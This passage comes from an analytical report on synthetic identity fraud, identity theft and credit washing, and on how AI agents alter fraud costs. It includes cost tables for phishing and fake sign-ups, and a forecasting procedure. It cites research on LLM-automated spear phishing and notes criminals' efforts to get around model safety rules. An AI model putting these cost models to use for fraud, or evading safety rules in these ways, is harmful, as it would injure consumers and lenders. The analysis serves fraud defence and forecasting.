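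SentiLink's data fit this expectation. Identity theft averaged 4.81 percent of applications in the first half of 2025 (Custer, 2025, *What Happened to Identity Fraud Rates in 1H 2025?*) and 5.61 percent in the second half, when it peaked at 6.75 percent in Christmas week. In the first half of 2026 it averaged 6.12 percent, the highest half-year average the company has recorded (SentiLink, 2026, *Identity Theft Hit a Record 6.12% of Applications in Early 2026*). The rate fell within that half-year, but SentiLink doubts the decline will last because the rate also rose in the second halves of 2024 and 2025.

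Between the two halves of 2025, the synthetic identity rate fell by 0.29 percentage points while the identity theft rate rose by 0.80. If fraudsters had replaced every missing synthetic application with one in a stolen name, the switch would explain only 36 percent of the rise. Both rates count applications, though, and a person who abandons 50 carefully maintained synthetic identities might send thousands of applications in stolen names, so a few such people could account for much more of the rise.

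The products that identity thieves choose suggest a different business from bust-out fraud. In late 2025, identity theft averaged more than 10 percent of applications for deposit accounts and more than 9 percent in telecommunications, but only 2.82 percent for credit cards, according to a SentiLink release. A bust-out specialist looking for a quicker route to the same credit would concentrate on cards and loans. Deposit accounts are more useful for receiving stolen money, and phone contracts for getting handsets to resell. An earlier SentiLink study of breach victims (2025) also found that fraudsters preferred deposit accounts and telecom services to auto loans, which take longer to pay out.

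Some identity thieves also look for accounts where fraud is detected slowly. Custer (2026), in *Fraudsters Are Picking Their Targets More Carefully, and Getting Better at Hiding*, describes their growing interest in home-equity credit lines, which let owners borrow against their houses, and in 401(k) retirement accounts. People may not log in to a retirement account for years. The thief gets some of the time an invented identity offers, along with a balance the victim has already built up.

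The Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026) counts more than 471 million data breach notices to victims in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. But a stolen Social Security number already cost only a dollar years earlier, so the extra stolen data probably saved thieves little.

### Account takeover and a shrinking total

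In an account takeover, a thief gains control of a real customer's existing account. TransUnion found that takeovers rose from 2.3 percent of the digital fraud its clients reported worldwide in 2024 to 3.14 percent in 2025. Over the same period, the share of all transactions that clients suspected of fraud fell from 4.8 to 3.8 percent.

The 37 percent rise in takeovers' share of reported fraud overstates their growth, because total reported fraud shrank. The number of transactions reported as takeovers rose by 13 percent, which implies that the total fell by about 18 percent (1.13 ÷ 1.37 = 0.82). TransUnion's figures for credit card fraud, whose share fell by 27 percent and volume by 40 percent, imply the same decline. About two-thirds of the rise in the takeover share therefore came from the decline in other fraud.

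TransUnion offers several possible reasons for that decline. Clients may be processing more genuine transactions, may have adjusted their systems to catch only the larger risks, or may be missing better disguised fraud. Criminals may also be approaching consumers directly. In *As AI-Driven Fraud Grows More Sophisticated, Advanced Digital Defense Becomes Essential* (2026), TransUnion warns that a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less crime. The warning is reasonable, but TransUnion sells fraud protection and so benefits from making it, and the figures can't show whether fraud was missed or never took place.

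Existing customers can account for most suspected fraud without a strong shift towards their accounts, because most transactions involve them. Later data in EconoTimes' *TransUnion Says 81% of Suspected Digital Fraud Involved Existing Customer Interactions* (2026) put their share at 81 percent for the first half of 2026. If 8 in every 100 transactions were sign-ups and 8.3 percent of those were suspect, the rate TransUnion found for 2025, existing customers would reach that share with a suspect rate of only 3.1 percent. A sign-up would still be more than twice as likely to be suspect as any other transaction.

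Account takeover and new-account fraud also make each other easier. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026) counts 158 people who suffered both, the second most common combination among repeat victims. A thief who controls someone's email account can use it to open new accounts in that person's name. Biometric Update reports that some mule accounts are in invented names, so more takeovers could also increase demand for synthetic identities that are never used to borrow. Such accounts would not appear in TransUnion's lending exposure.

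### False disputes and a second bust-out

After the bust-out, Sam's credit file contains $28,000 of bad debt and is almost worthless. If credit washing, a false claim of identity theft, clears the debt, the file looks clean again and keeps its years of punctual payments, so a second bust-out would not need another two-year build-up. This is the only stage where cheap automation could shorten the wait considerably, since a dispute is mostly paperwork.

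TransUnion reports that removals of written-off debts at consumers' request grew by 595 percent between January 2024 and June 2026, and it calls these removals "closely correlated" with credit washing. The total was $422 million at the end of 2023, so if the percentage refers to dollars, the total reached about $2.9 billion by mid-2026.

Some of the growth must come from real victims, since identity theft was also rising. But SentiLink's identity theft rate rose by about 27 percent between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, far too little to explain a sevenfold increase in removals unless victims also became much more likely to dispute their debts. Fraud disputes made up 13 percent of all disputes in both 2024 and 2025, while the debt removed more than doubled. Either the number of disputes of every kind grew quickly, or more of them succeeded, or they concerned larger debts.

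None of these figures separates invented people from real borrowers who falsely deny their own debts. Real borrowers may well be the majority, because many more of them than synthetic identities have bad debts to remove. The growth is therefore better evidence of a cheap form of fraud spreading than of synthetic identities returning for a second bust-out.

### Why synthetic rates have not risen

Applications have become cheaper to submit, yet the synthetic identity rate in the United States has stayed within its old range and recently declined. The limits on upkeep and cashing out could explain a flat rate, but a decline would need an additional explanation.

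Better detection is a plausible cause. Because SentiLink's rate includes refused applications, catching more fakes lowers it only if some fraudsters give up. Some might, since Sam's $233 profit would disappear if the share of identities that survive to the bust-out fell from 20 to just under 17 percent. The timing fits less well, because the Social Security Administration opened its matching service to all eligible lenders in February 2022 but exposure kept rising until the end of 2024. Slow adoption could explain the delay.

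Tighter lending would reduce exposure by lowering credit limits and approvals. It should not reduce applications, since a fraudster refused by one lender usually tries another. Exposure and applications have both fallen, so tighter lending can explain at most part of the decline. It may matter most in auto lending, where exposure fell furthest. Auto lending is also the only industry in which SentiLink found more first-party fraud than identity theft, with a rate above 5 percent. Some people who would once have invented a borrower may now apply under their own names and lie about their income, although SentiLink has not tracked first-party fraud long enough to show a trend.

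Slow discovery could hide a rise in synthetic identity fraud, because charge-offs often come months or years after an application, as Custer notes. But if lenders were recognising synthetic accounts late, TransUnion should have revised its past exposure figures upwards, and it revised them downwards. Fraudsters also have to apply before they can build up credit, so a surge should appear in applications long before it appears in losses. An undetected surge is still possible if the new identities look genuine enough to pass undetected through the models behind both companies' figures.

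British data also support the idea that fraudsters are moving to stolen identities. Cifas, a British non-profit that runs a national fraud database, recorded nearly 130,000 cases of identity fraud in the first half of 2026, up 9 percent on a year earlier (Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026)). Among these cases, reports of false identities fell by 35 percent, while impersonation using the victim's real address rose by 12 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026*. British lenders don't use the American matching service, so it can't explain the change there. Cifas still reports growing concern about synthetic identities, and a convincing fake may never enter its database.

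By contrast, Equifax Canada found that synthetic identities doubled as a share of fraudulent applications between 2022 and 2024, but that was an earlier period, when American exposure was also rising.

Detection and movement are hard to separate because detection can cause movement. A Social Security match stops Sam but not the thief with the nurse's details, so a lender that starts matching should see fewer invented applicants and more stolen identities. Lenders could test this by comparing how their applications changed after they began matching with how applications changed over the same period at similar lenders that had not yet started. If stolen identities rose equally in both groups, matching would not be the cause.

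## What AI agents change in the attacker's costs

An AI agent mainly replaces labour, including the work a person used to do when a script got stuck. It can't supply a working phone number or shorten the wait before a bust-out. The profit an agent adds for a fraudster therefore depends largely on labour's share of the cost per attempt, c.

### Costs that fall and costs that stay

| Cost | Effect of an AI agent | Price, where known |
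|---|---|---|
| Writing messages | Falls sharply | 34 minutes of work for a personalised email, or about four cents of AI use in 2024 |
| Producing document images | Falls | Unknown |
| Filling in forms | Falls where scripts don't work | $0.25 for five minutes of a worker's time at $3 an hour, or about $3 for an AI session on a bank's website in early 2025 |
| Conversations with staff or victims | Falls sharply | Unknown |
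| Upkeep of many accounts | Labour falls, but not deposits or postal addresses | Varies by scheme |
| Phone numbers | None | $0.26 for an American code |
| Network addresses | None | Unknown |
| Genuine personal data | Little | $1 for a stolen Social Security number |
| Waiting | None | Up to two years before a bust-out |
| Cashing out | Little | A share of the payout |

An AI agent would save almost no labour where a script already handles the sign-up. Where a person fills in the form, an agent that cost nothing would cut the cost per attempt from $0.52 to $0.27, which covers the phone code and other inputs. In Scheme A, the hypothetical quick scheme, that would raise the profit per attempt from $1.88 to $2.13.

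Agents save more where each identity needs hours of attention, as with California's fake students, who have to hand in coursework. Software that did all the labour would also double the profit from Sam's bust-out, but it wouldn't change the wait or the cash-out loss.

### What AI saved in a phishing experiment

Researchers have measured the saving most directly for phishing. For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. Each then received one of four kinds of email containing a link.

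Only 12 percent of recipients clicked on the control email, which was adapted from ordinary spam. An email written by human experts got 54 percent, as did emails that an AI tool researched, wrote and sent by itself. When a person checked the AI's work first, the rate was 56 percent. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates for the expert and AI emails could differ by more than 20 percentage points.

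The AI tool searched the web for each person and compiled a profile. These profiles were accurate and useful in 88 percent of cases and described the wrong person in 4 percent. The team took 34 minutes per target to do the same research and writing by hand, while the AI did it for about four cents.

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack yields $136, based on industry figures. Nobody had a good estimate of the share of clicks that lead to a payout, so they used 2.35 percent, the median rate at which clicks become sales in legitimate marketing. The table applies their figures to one email, with labour at $5.47 an hour, the average Russian wage. The cost includes one cent for the web domain used to send it.

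| | Human expert | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Labour per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
| Cost per email | $2.75 | $0.14 |
| Click rate | 54% | 54% |
| Expected take per email | $1.73 | $1.72 |
| Profit per email | −$1.01 | $1.58 |

The AI email brings in the same amount for about a twentieth of the cost, which turns a loss into a profit. This comparison favours the AI too much, because the experts wrote a single email and sent it to everyone in their group. Their half hour of work costs $0.11 per recipient when spread over 25 people, which would make their email slightly cheaper than the AI's. The AI has a clear advantage only when the recipients have too little in common to receive the same email, which Heiding and colleagues expect in larger groups.

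The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their profit estimates too high. At $5.47 an hour, a person who spent more than about 32 minutes on each click would use up the whole $1.58. Replies are expensive to handle, which is also why Herley's Nigerian scammers put off all but the most gullible people. With an agent that handled replies for a few cents each, scammers would no longer have that reason to put people off and could afford to pursue many more.

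Building the tool took an estimated 260 hours, worth $16,120 at an engineer's wage. At a profit of $1.58 per email, the attacker would recover that cost after about 10,200 emails. If only 0.6 percent of clicks led to a payment, it would take about 54,000 emails. A coding agent that did nine-tenths of the work at negligible cost would reduce the 10,200 emails to about 1,020.

AI can also lower the attacker's success rate. In the same study, Anthropic's AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97 percent of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 genuine ones. If every recipient had such a filter, the expected take would drop from $1.72 to about $0.05, which is less than the cost of the AI email. But 18 genuine emails are too few to show that the filter is safe. A filter that wrongly flagged 15 percent of genuine emails would still have about a 5 percent chance of flagging none of the 18.

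### Attacks that were possible but too expensive

By early 2025, AI models could do more complicated work, but at a higher price. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) tests several attacks that had previously required skilled human work on each victim or program. It calculates the value of an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing the attack. By this reasoning, attackers have concentrated on software with millions of users because the profit from attacking a small program wouldn't cover the cost of finding a flaw in it.

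Carlini and colleagues spent $270 having a model examine 200 browser add-ons, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported 54 flaws, and the researchers checked them by hand. They found that 19 were real and three were serious. That is $90 per serious flaw, not counting the labour of checking, and they judged it too expensive for programs with so few users.

Carlini and colleagues searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron for passwords. Standard software found just over 300 for $1.50, while a model found more than 600 for $60 to $100. They calculate that using the model pays off only if a password is worth more than $0.40. Thieves already have far more stolen bank passwords than their money mules can use, so many of the extra ones would probably be worth less than that.

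The closest test to an online application was a $500 transfer on a bank's website, which a model completed in 11 clicks and seven typed entries while a researcher relayed its instructions. The AI processing cost about $3. The bank normally asks for a second confirmation before paying a new recipient, so a thief would need more than the model. At that price, an agent would have cost 12 times as much as a worker who fills in a form in five minutes, and more than the $2.40 that an average attempt in Scheme A brings in.

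### Falling prices for the same ability

Carlini and colleagues expected the attacks to become affordable because the price of a given level of AI performance had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 "over the past three years". The research organisation Epoch AI calculated that range, but for the fall in a single year. Even a ninefold yearly fall compounds to more than 700-fold over three years. The price of matching GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, on difficult science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI cautions that the fastest declines were the most recent and may not last.

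*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found a slower decline, 5- to 10-fold a year, using prices from April 2024 to October 2025. It measured the cost of completing a whole test rather than the price per token, the short piece of text AI companies charge for. Newer models often produce long chains of reasoning, so a task can stay expensive even when each token is cheap. On one science test, the price fell 31-fold a year at the highest level of performance and 1.7-fold at the lowest.

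The table applies these rates to the $3 bank session over the 18 months to November 2026. It adds $0.27 for a phone code and the other inputs, and shows the success rate Scheme A would need to break even.

| Yearly fall in price | AI cost per session | Total cost per application | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $3.27 | 1.4% |
| 1.7 times | $1.35 | $1.62 | 0.7% |
| 5 times | $0.27 | $0.54 | 0.2% |
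| 10 times | $0.09 | $0.36 | 0.15% |
| 31 times | $0.02 | $0.29 | 0.12% |

At its assumed success rate of 1 percent, Scheme A would have lost money with an agent in May 2025 but would make money today at any of these rates of price decline. If AI prices fell fivefold a year, the agent would now cost about the same as the $3-an-hour worker, and if they fell tenfold, it would cost less than half as much. Further price falls would matter little. Even if the AI cost fell from $0.09 to nothing, the other $0.27 would remain, so the total would fall by only a quarter.

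The projection assumes that prices kept falling at the same rate after October 2025 and that the agent succeeds the first time. Agents have become more capable since the test, so they should need fewer retries.

Fraudsters who need the strongest models may save much less. Gundlach and colleagues found that the total cost of running the tests stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and produced longer reasoning. A fraudster who only needs to fill in forms can keep using a cheap model, but one who faces better defences every year may have to keep buying better models.

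### Home connections and old phone numbers

Residential proxies route a fraudster's connection through home users' internet lines, so each application appears to come from an ordinary household. This helps fraudsters get past checks for applications that share a network address. They need these proxies as much with an AI agent as with a script.

In the first half of 2026, SentiLink observed several identity theft attacks that used residential proxies missing from the main commercial detection lists. The attackers also gave phone numbers and email addresses that had once belonged to their victims, which made the applications look more genuine. SentiLink attributes the growing supply of residential proxies partly to the AI boom. A plausible reason is that companies also rent these proxies to collect web pages for training AI models.

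SentiLink expects more attacks of this kind. The forecast is plausible, but SentiLink has a commercial interest in it, and its article gives neither the number of attacks nor the price of the connections.

These tools mainly affect the success rate, p, and a higher p can be worth more to a fraudster than cheaper labour. If a better connection raised Scheme A's success rate from 1 to 1.5 percent, the expected take would rise by $1.20, almost five times what a free agent would save on filling in the form. A lender that concentrates on spotting AI-written text could therefore miss the more valuable improvement in the success rate.

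Cheaper labour could also make the remaining inputs more expensive. If agents let more people attempt fraud, demand for phone numbers and home internet connections will rise, and their prices may rise too, as the price of WhatsApp codes did before elections. Fraudsters could therefore end up paying some of what they save on labour to the people who sell them numbers.

Agents can help with only some of the personal data a fraudster needs. The phishing tool compiled accurate profiles of real people from public web pages, which helps someone impersonate a nurse but is less useful for Sam, who has no past to look up. An agent can invent a childhood for him, but it can't make a Social Security number match his name in the government's records.

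### How far criminals have adopted AI

Much of the evidence about criminals' use of AI comes from security companies and AI developers, whose data outsiders usually can't examine. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) argues that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. It gives the example of an Anthropic report that cyber-espionage groups had used the company's coding assistant to run widely available hacking tools on a larger scale. A published rebuttal suggested that these attempts often failed. Such reports can establish that a technique exists, but they provide little evidence of how many criminals profit from it.

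Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals write to each other. They searched an archive of cybercrime forums and selected 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. The search terms included common words such as "model" and "prompt", so the total overstates interest in AI. The researchers read about 3,200 of the threads closely.

AI spread mainly in businesses that already ran on bulk automation, such as social media bots and web pages designed to attract search traffic. Criminals also used it for the opening messages in frauds and for some romance scams. Beginners got little from AI coding tools, because ready-made scripts were easier to use. Experienced programmers saved some time, mostly on ordinary software. The apparent developers of one chatbot sold to criminals described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

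The forum users also complained about the safety rules in mainstream models. After late 2024, ways around the rules became hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. Heiding and colleagues had much less trouble with phishing emails in 2024, because a phishing email can differ from a genuine invitation only in the sender's intention. Safety rules therefore seem to hinder openly criminal requests but do little to stop ordinary-looking text. This fits the pattern of adoption, in which criminals use AI more for messages than for malicious software.

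These findings cover the period up to the end of 2025 and may be out of date. Threads mentioning Claude increased rapidly in early 2026. Interest in Claude doesn't show that criminals profit from it, but forum users were also reselling AI accounts and looking for cheaper ones after reaching their usage limits. Someone who pays for extra capacity is probably using it, although many of the coding projects that users described were legal.

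Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, examined which parts of a fraud operation people discuss in connection with AI. They collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud communities on one forum, from February 2018 to January 2026. Of these, 1,102 (0.3 percent) mentioned AI, and 62 percent of those mentions were in the community for technical tools. Mentions averaged 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release and 29 per month afterwards.

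The bank fraud and money laundering communities mentioned AI only eight times in total. At the average rate for non-technical communities, they would have mentioned it about 24 times. The first mentions also came late, 18 months after ChatGPT's release in the bank fraud community and 27 months after in the laundering community. This fits the expectation that agents help little with cashing out. However, people who launder money may avoid discussing their methods, and people who use AI every day may no longer think it worth mentioning.

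The forum's users also specialised, with about 72 percent taking part in only one stage of fraud. Only 259 were active in both the bank fraud and laundering communities, compared with about 890 expected by chance. So the people who learn to save labour with AI are seldom the ones who turn payouts into cash.

Sundriyal and colleagues nevertheless expect that if AI ever becomes important in practical fraud work, it will do so first in laundering. Posts in the laundering community get a median of four comments, compared with two in the bank fraud community, perhaps because each case needs its own solution. An agent that advised well on such cases could reduce the cash-out loss, k, although it could not replace the person whose name is on the account.

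Transaction data show more automation but don't identify how much of it uses AI. LexisNexis recorded 59 percent more bot attacks in 2025, according to Insurance Journal. LexisNexis counted AI agents separately and found only about 1,000 events in January 2025, in a network that handles more than 100 billion transactions a year. Agent traffic then grew quickly, rising 450 percent in the fourth quarter. Most of it involved card payments, and LexisNexis saw no sign of malicious intent. An agent that imitated a person well enough might not appear in this count.

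A LexisNexis executive also says that attackers increasingly rely on AI-driven tools. That may be true, but the 59 percent figure doesn't distinguish those tools from older bots. It also doesn't show that more attacks succeeded, and TransUnion's clients suspected fraud in a smaller share of transactions that year.

Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the count could be too high or too low. It is also a poor measure of synthetic identity fraud, which usually leaves no victim to complain.

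Rising costs for defenders are even weaker evidence. Randall (2026), in *AI-assisted fraud costs US financial firms $5.47 per dollar lost*, reports that each dollar of fraud now costs US financial firms $5.47 in total, up from $4.00. That ratio can rise even when attackers steal less. If losses fell by a third while firms' other fraud costs stayed the same, the ratio would rise from $4.00 to $5.50.

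## How to forecast which misuse becomes profitable

Cheaper attempts can make a previously unprofitable attack profitable, or slightly increase the profit from one that already makes money. An analyst can often predict which will happen by estimating the attack's costs and revenue beforehand. Most published fraud forecasts instead extrapolate from a national total.

### The procedure

1. List the candidate attacks, including those that are technically possible but that nobody seems to carry out. A price cut matters most for these.
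2. Itemise the cost of one attempt, such as phone codes, personal data, documents, network connections and minutes of labour. Give a range for any price that nobody publishes.
3. Mark the items that an AI agent replaces. This is mostly labour.
4. Make only the marked items 10 times cheaper, then 100 times, and recompute the break-even success rate, c ÷ (V × (1 − k)), each time.
5. Find the limiting factor by asking what attackers would run out of if they made ten times as many attempts.
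6. Estimate how the defender will respond and how long that will take.
7. Choose indicators, and decide in advance what level of each would change the forecast.
8. Record the forecast with a probability, a deadline and the source that will settle it.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a payment app gives each new customer a $10 reward. Its sign-up form changes too often for scripts to keep up, so a fraudster has to pay people $3 an hour to complete it. Each attempt takes ten minutes, and one in 20 earns the reward. The fraudster loses 20 percent of the reward when cashing out. The phone code costs $0.26, which is the American average, and the other figures are invented.

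| Per attempt | Human labour | Labour 10 times cheaper | Labour 100 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | $0.50 | $0.05 | $0.005 |
| Phone code | $0.26 | $0.26 | $0.26 |
| Other inputs | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |
| Total cost | $0.81 | $0.36 | $0.315 |
| Expected take | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Profit | −$0.41 | $0.04 | $0.085 |
| Break-even success rate | 10.1% | 4.5% | 3.9% |

The first tenfold cut turns a loss into a small profit, and the second adds less than five cents. An analyst who assumed that every item, including the phone code, became ten times cheaper would predict a profit of $0.32 per attempt, which is eight times too high.

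The next table starts from the middle column, where labour costs a tenth as much, and varies one input at a time from a low value to a high one.

| Input | Low | Central | High | Profit at low value | Profit at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 2% | 5% | 15% | −$0.20 | $0.84 |
| Payout | $5 | $10 | $20 | −$0.16 | $0.44 |
| Phone code | $0.13 | $0.26 | $0.52 | $0.17 | −$0.22 |
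| Cash-out loss | 10% | 20% | 40% | $0.09 | −$0.06 |
| Other inputs | $0.01 | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.08 | −$0.01 |
| Labour before the price cut | $0.20 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $0.07 | −$0.01 |

Profit depends most on the success rate. It changes by $1.04 across the success rate's range, compared with $0.08 across the range for labour. This is partly because the success rate has the widest range. But a 10 percent change in either the success rate or the payout still changes profit by four cents, compared with half a cent for the same change in labour. Once an agent has made labour cheap, an analyst learns more from a better estimate of the success rate than from the latest AI prices.

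Ranges can also give a rough probability that an attack is profitable. Suppose the success rate, payout and code price vary independently, each taking its central value half the time and its low and high values a quarter of the time each. The attack is then profitable in 22 percent of cases with human labour, 56 percent with labour ten times cheaper and 64 percent with labour 100 times cheaper.

These probabilities don't account for the defender's response. If setting up the attack costs $2,000, a fraudster earning $0.04 per attempt needs 50,000 attempts to recover it. At 10,000 attempts a month, that takes five months, by which time the app's operator has paid out $25,000 in false rewards and has probably noticed. With a success rate of 15 percent, the fraudster recovers the $2,000 in about a week.

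If the app responds after three months, the attack needs a profit of about $0.07 per attempt to be worth starting, and the middle probability drops from 56 to 44 percent. Real delays vary widely. Google blocked the free phone numbers behind many fake accounts within a few months, while California's community colleges suspected a fifth of their applicants of fraud in 2021 but didn't get their AI filter until 2025. Over four years, a fraudster could recover the $2,000 with a profit of less than half a cent per attempt.

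The limiting factor here is probably how long the app's operator tolerates the attack, since it can end the attack by paying rewards later. Helpers matter less than in a bust-out because the attacker doesn't need a jeweller or sham company to get $8 of usable cash.

### Indicators to watch

Outsiders can follow only one of these indicators daily, the market price of a verified account or of the phone code behind it. In the worked forecast, an attacker with an agent breaks even when a code costs $0.30, so the attack is barely profitable at the current price of $0.26. With human labour, it would lose $0.15 per attempt even if codes were free. Code prices are therefore of little use to the app in forecasting attacks until agents can complete its form.

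Attempts per success is the inverse of the success rate. An attack using human labour is profitable only if the fraudster needs fewer than ten attempts per success, while an attack using an agent is profitable below 22. An app that stops 19 attempts out of 20 is therefore still profitable to attack with an agent, though not with human labour. The app also has to count successes it discovers late. If it misses half of all successes, it will record 40 attempts per success when the true number is 20, and will wrongly conclude that attacks using an agent are unprofitable.

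The average payout can change in ways that the number of cases doesn't show. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center. Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, but the reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million, so the average loss rose from $63 to about $1,130. Complaints about criminals impersonating government officials more than doubled, while the average loss fell from about $27,800 to $24,600. Better targeting or more persuasive messages would be expected to produce the first pattern, and cheaper attempts the second. Neither pattern proves its cause, because people's willingness to complain also changes.

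The average payout from a synthetic identity is hard to track across companies. Equifax puts the average charge-off at roughly $13,000 per identity, according to the Miami Herald's *Equifax flagged how synthetic identify fraud is slipping past every lender*, while Auriemma's 2016 figure was more than $15,000 per case. The difference could reflect a decline or only a difference in how the companies count.

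Comparing trends across fraud types shows whether an attack has stopped or moved. A specialist quoted in CU Times' *CUs Must Prepare for Wave of Post-Pandemic Synthetic Fraud* (2021) said synthetic fraud slowed in 2020 because lenders had better defences and because fraudsters had turned to new opportunities such as the Paycheck Protection Program, the government's pandemic loans to businesses. A lender that watched only its own applications would have credited its defences with the whole decline.

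A similar shift may have happened in 2025. Javelin Strategy & Research's *Fraud Losses Stabilize, But AI-Driven Threats Are Eroding Trust* (2026) reports that identity fraud and scams together cost $38 billion, down $9 billion, while new-account fraud rose sharply. An analyst who followed only the total would have missed the rise in new-account fraud, the category most relevant to fake sign-ups.

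Sign-up indicators also miss what happens later. TransUnion's *Synthetic Identities Gain Power From the Trust Organizations Give Them* reports that 84 percent of suspected digital fraud occurs after account creation. This doesn't mean sign-ups are safe, because existing customers make most transactions, but it is a reason to follow new accounts for months.

### Writing a forecast that can fail

A forecast for the payment app might read, "By 31 December 2027, the app will have cancelled more than 5 percent of its new-customer rewards as fraudulent in at least one quarter, according to its quarterly accounts. The probability is 30 percent." This is lower than the 44 percent above because attackers may not notice the opportunity or may already earn more elsewhere.

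A common way to score such a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The 30 percent forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't, while someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 every time. One result proves little, so the analyst should keep the scores of many forecasts, along with the cost estimates behind them. If the attack never comes, the estimates may show whether the analyst assumed too high a success rate or too slow a defender.

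### How past forecasts have done

Older forecasts of synthetic identity fraud were right about direction at best. In 2020 Aite Group, now Datos Insights, expected losses on unsecured credit to grow from $1.8 billion in 2020 to $2.42 billion in 2023. TransUnion published this forecast in the same release that reported a drop in synthetic fraud. The balances that TransUnion attributed to synthetic borrowers then grew by about half between late 2020 and the end of 2022. Nobody has independently measured the 2023 loss, so the forecast amount can't be checked.

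In 2022 the identity company Socure predicted that synthetic fraud would reach $5 billion in 2024, double its estimate for 2022, according to Biometric Update's *Synthetic identity fraud to hit $5B in two years*. TransUnion's exposure figure grew by only about 22 percent between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024, from $2.7 billion to $3.3 billion, and TransUnion later revised the 2024 figure down. The two measures aren't strictly comparable because Socure counted more than credit, but a doubling looks unlikely.

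Mitek's *The business impact of synthetic identity fraud* reports that Datos Insights expects losses on unsecured credit to rise 6 percent, from $2.94 billion in 2025 to $3.12 billion in 2026. Mitek and the trade publication CFO Dive both quote growth of 16 percent a year, but the loss figures don't support that rate. The final figure for 2026 isn't available yet and will probably come from Datos Insights itself. Synthetic applications and exposure both fell in the first half of 2026, which is evidence against a rise, but losses lag applications by months or years, so the forecast could still prove right.

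The consulting firm Deloitte expects synthetic identity fraud to cause at least $23 billion in losses by 2030. It combined Auriemma's data on past fraud with the expected growth in card and other non-cash payments, and assumed that the fraud would grow every year. Losses would have to grow about 10 percent a year to rise from Auriemma's estimate of $6 billion in 2016 to $23 billion in 2030. Whether they are on track to do so depends on which estimate of current losses is used.

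| Estimate of yearly losses | Amount | Share of $23 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Datos Insights, 2025, unsecured credit only | $2.94 billion | 13% |
| Auriemma's 2016 figure, extended at 10% a year to 2025 | $14.2 billion | 62% |
| FiVerity's 2021 figure, which the Federal Reserve quotes | $20 billion | 87% |
| FiVerity, 2023 | $35 billion | 152% |

By the measure in the last row, losses had already passed the 2030 forecast when Deloitte published it, while by the measure in the first row they would have to grow about 51 percent a year to reach it. The forecast can't be proved wrong because Deloitte didn't say which data series to check it against.

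In another well-known forecast, Deloitte predicts that generative AI could enable US fraud losses of $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023, or growth of 32 percent a year. Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of fraud the FBI tracks for its exposure to generative AI and assigned growth rates to them. At 32 percent a year, losses would have reached $21.4 billion in 2025. The FBI counted $20.9 billion of reported losses that year, which is within 3 percent of that figure.

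This apparent success may come from counting losses that didn't involve AI. Deloitte's $12.3 billion for 2023 is almost the same as the $12.5 billion in total losses reported to the FBI that year, with or without AI. In 2025, complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about one twenty-fourth of the amount on Deloitte's projected path, though that count misses victims who didn't realise AI was involved.

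The total was also close even though the type of fraud Deloitte singled out barely grew. That type was business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. Deloitte estimated that AI could take email fraud to about $11.5 billion by 2027 in its most aggressive case. Reported losses were $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so they would have to nearly double in each of the next two years to reach that estimate. About half of the growth in the FBI's total came from investment fraud, which rose from $4.6 billion to $8.6 billion.

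Growth in total reported losses has also slowed, from 33 percent in 2024 to 26 percent in 2025. If they keep growing 26 percent a year, they would reach about $33 billion in 2027. That is between the $40 billion projection and Deloitte's conservative case, which is about $22 billion according to Biometric Update.

### Why extrapolated totals mislead

Extending the trend in total exposure assumes that whatever drove it will continue. TransUnion (2025) described exposure of $3.3 billion at the end of 2024 as an all-time high. It had risen 10 percent in 18 months, and another such rise would have taken it to $3.6 billion by mid-2026. Instead, it fell to $2.4 billion. Forecasters couldn't have predicted the fall from the total alone, because it doesn't show which attacks are near break-even or which defences lenders are about to introduce.

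A total can also depend on an assumed multiplier. *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (beSpacific, 2026) reports the Consumer Federation of America's estimate that Americans lost $148.2 billion to online scams and crimes in 2025. The estimate is the FBI's total multiplied by about seven to allow for unreported cases. The same multiplier turns the $893 million linked to AI into $6.3 billion. But a single multiplier for every kind of crime can't allow for differences in what people report. They may report a $50,000 loss far more often than a $50 one, and may be more or less likely to mention AI than other details.

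Juniper Research expects fraud to cost financial institutions worldwide $58.3 billion in 2030, up from $23 billion in 2025, according to Financial IT's *Fraud to Cost Financial Institutions $58.3 Billion by 2030 Globally* (2025). The 2025 figure covers all fraud against financial institutions worldwide, yet it is lower than FiVerity's 2023 figure for synthetic identity fraud in the United States alone. Either at least one of these figures is badly wrong or they count very different things.

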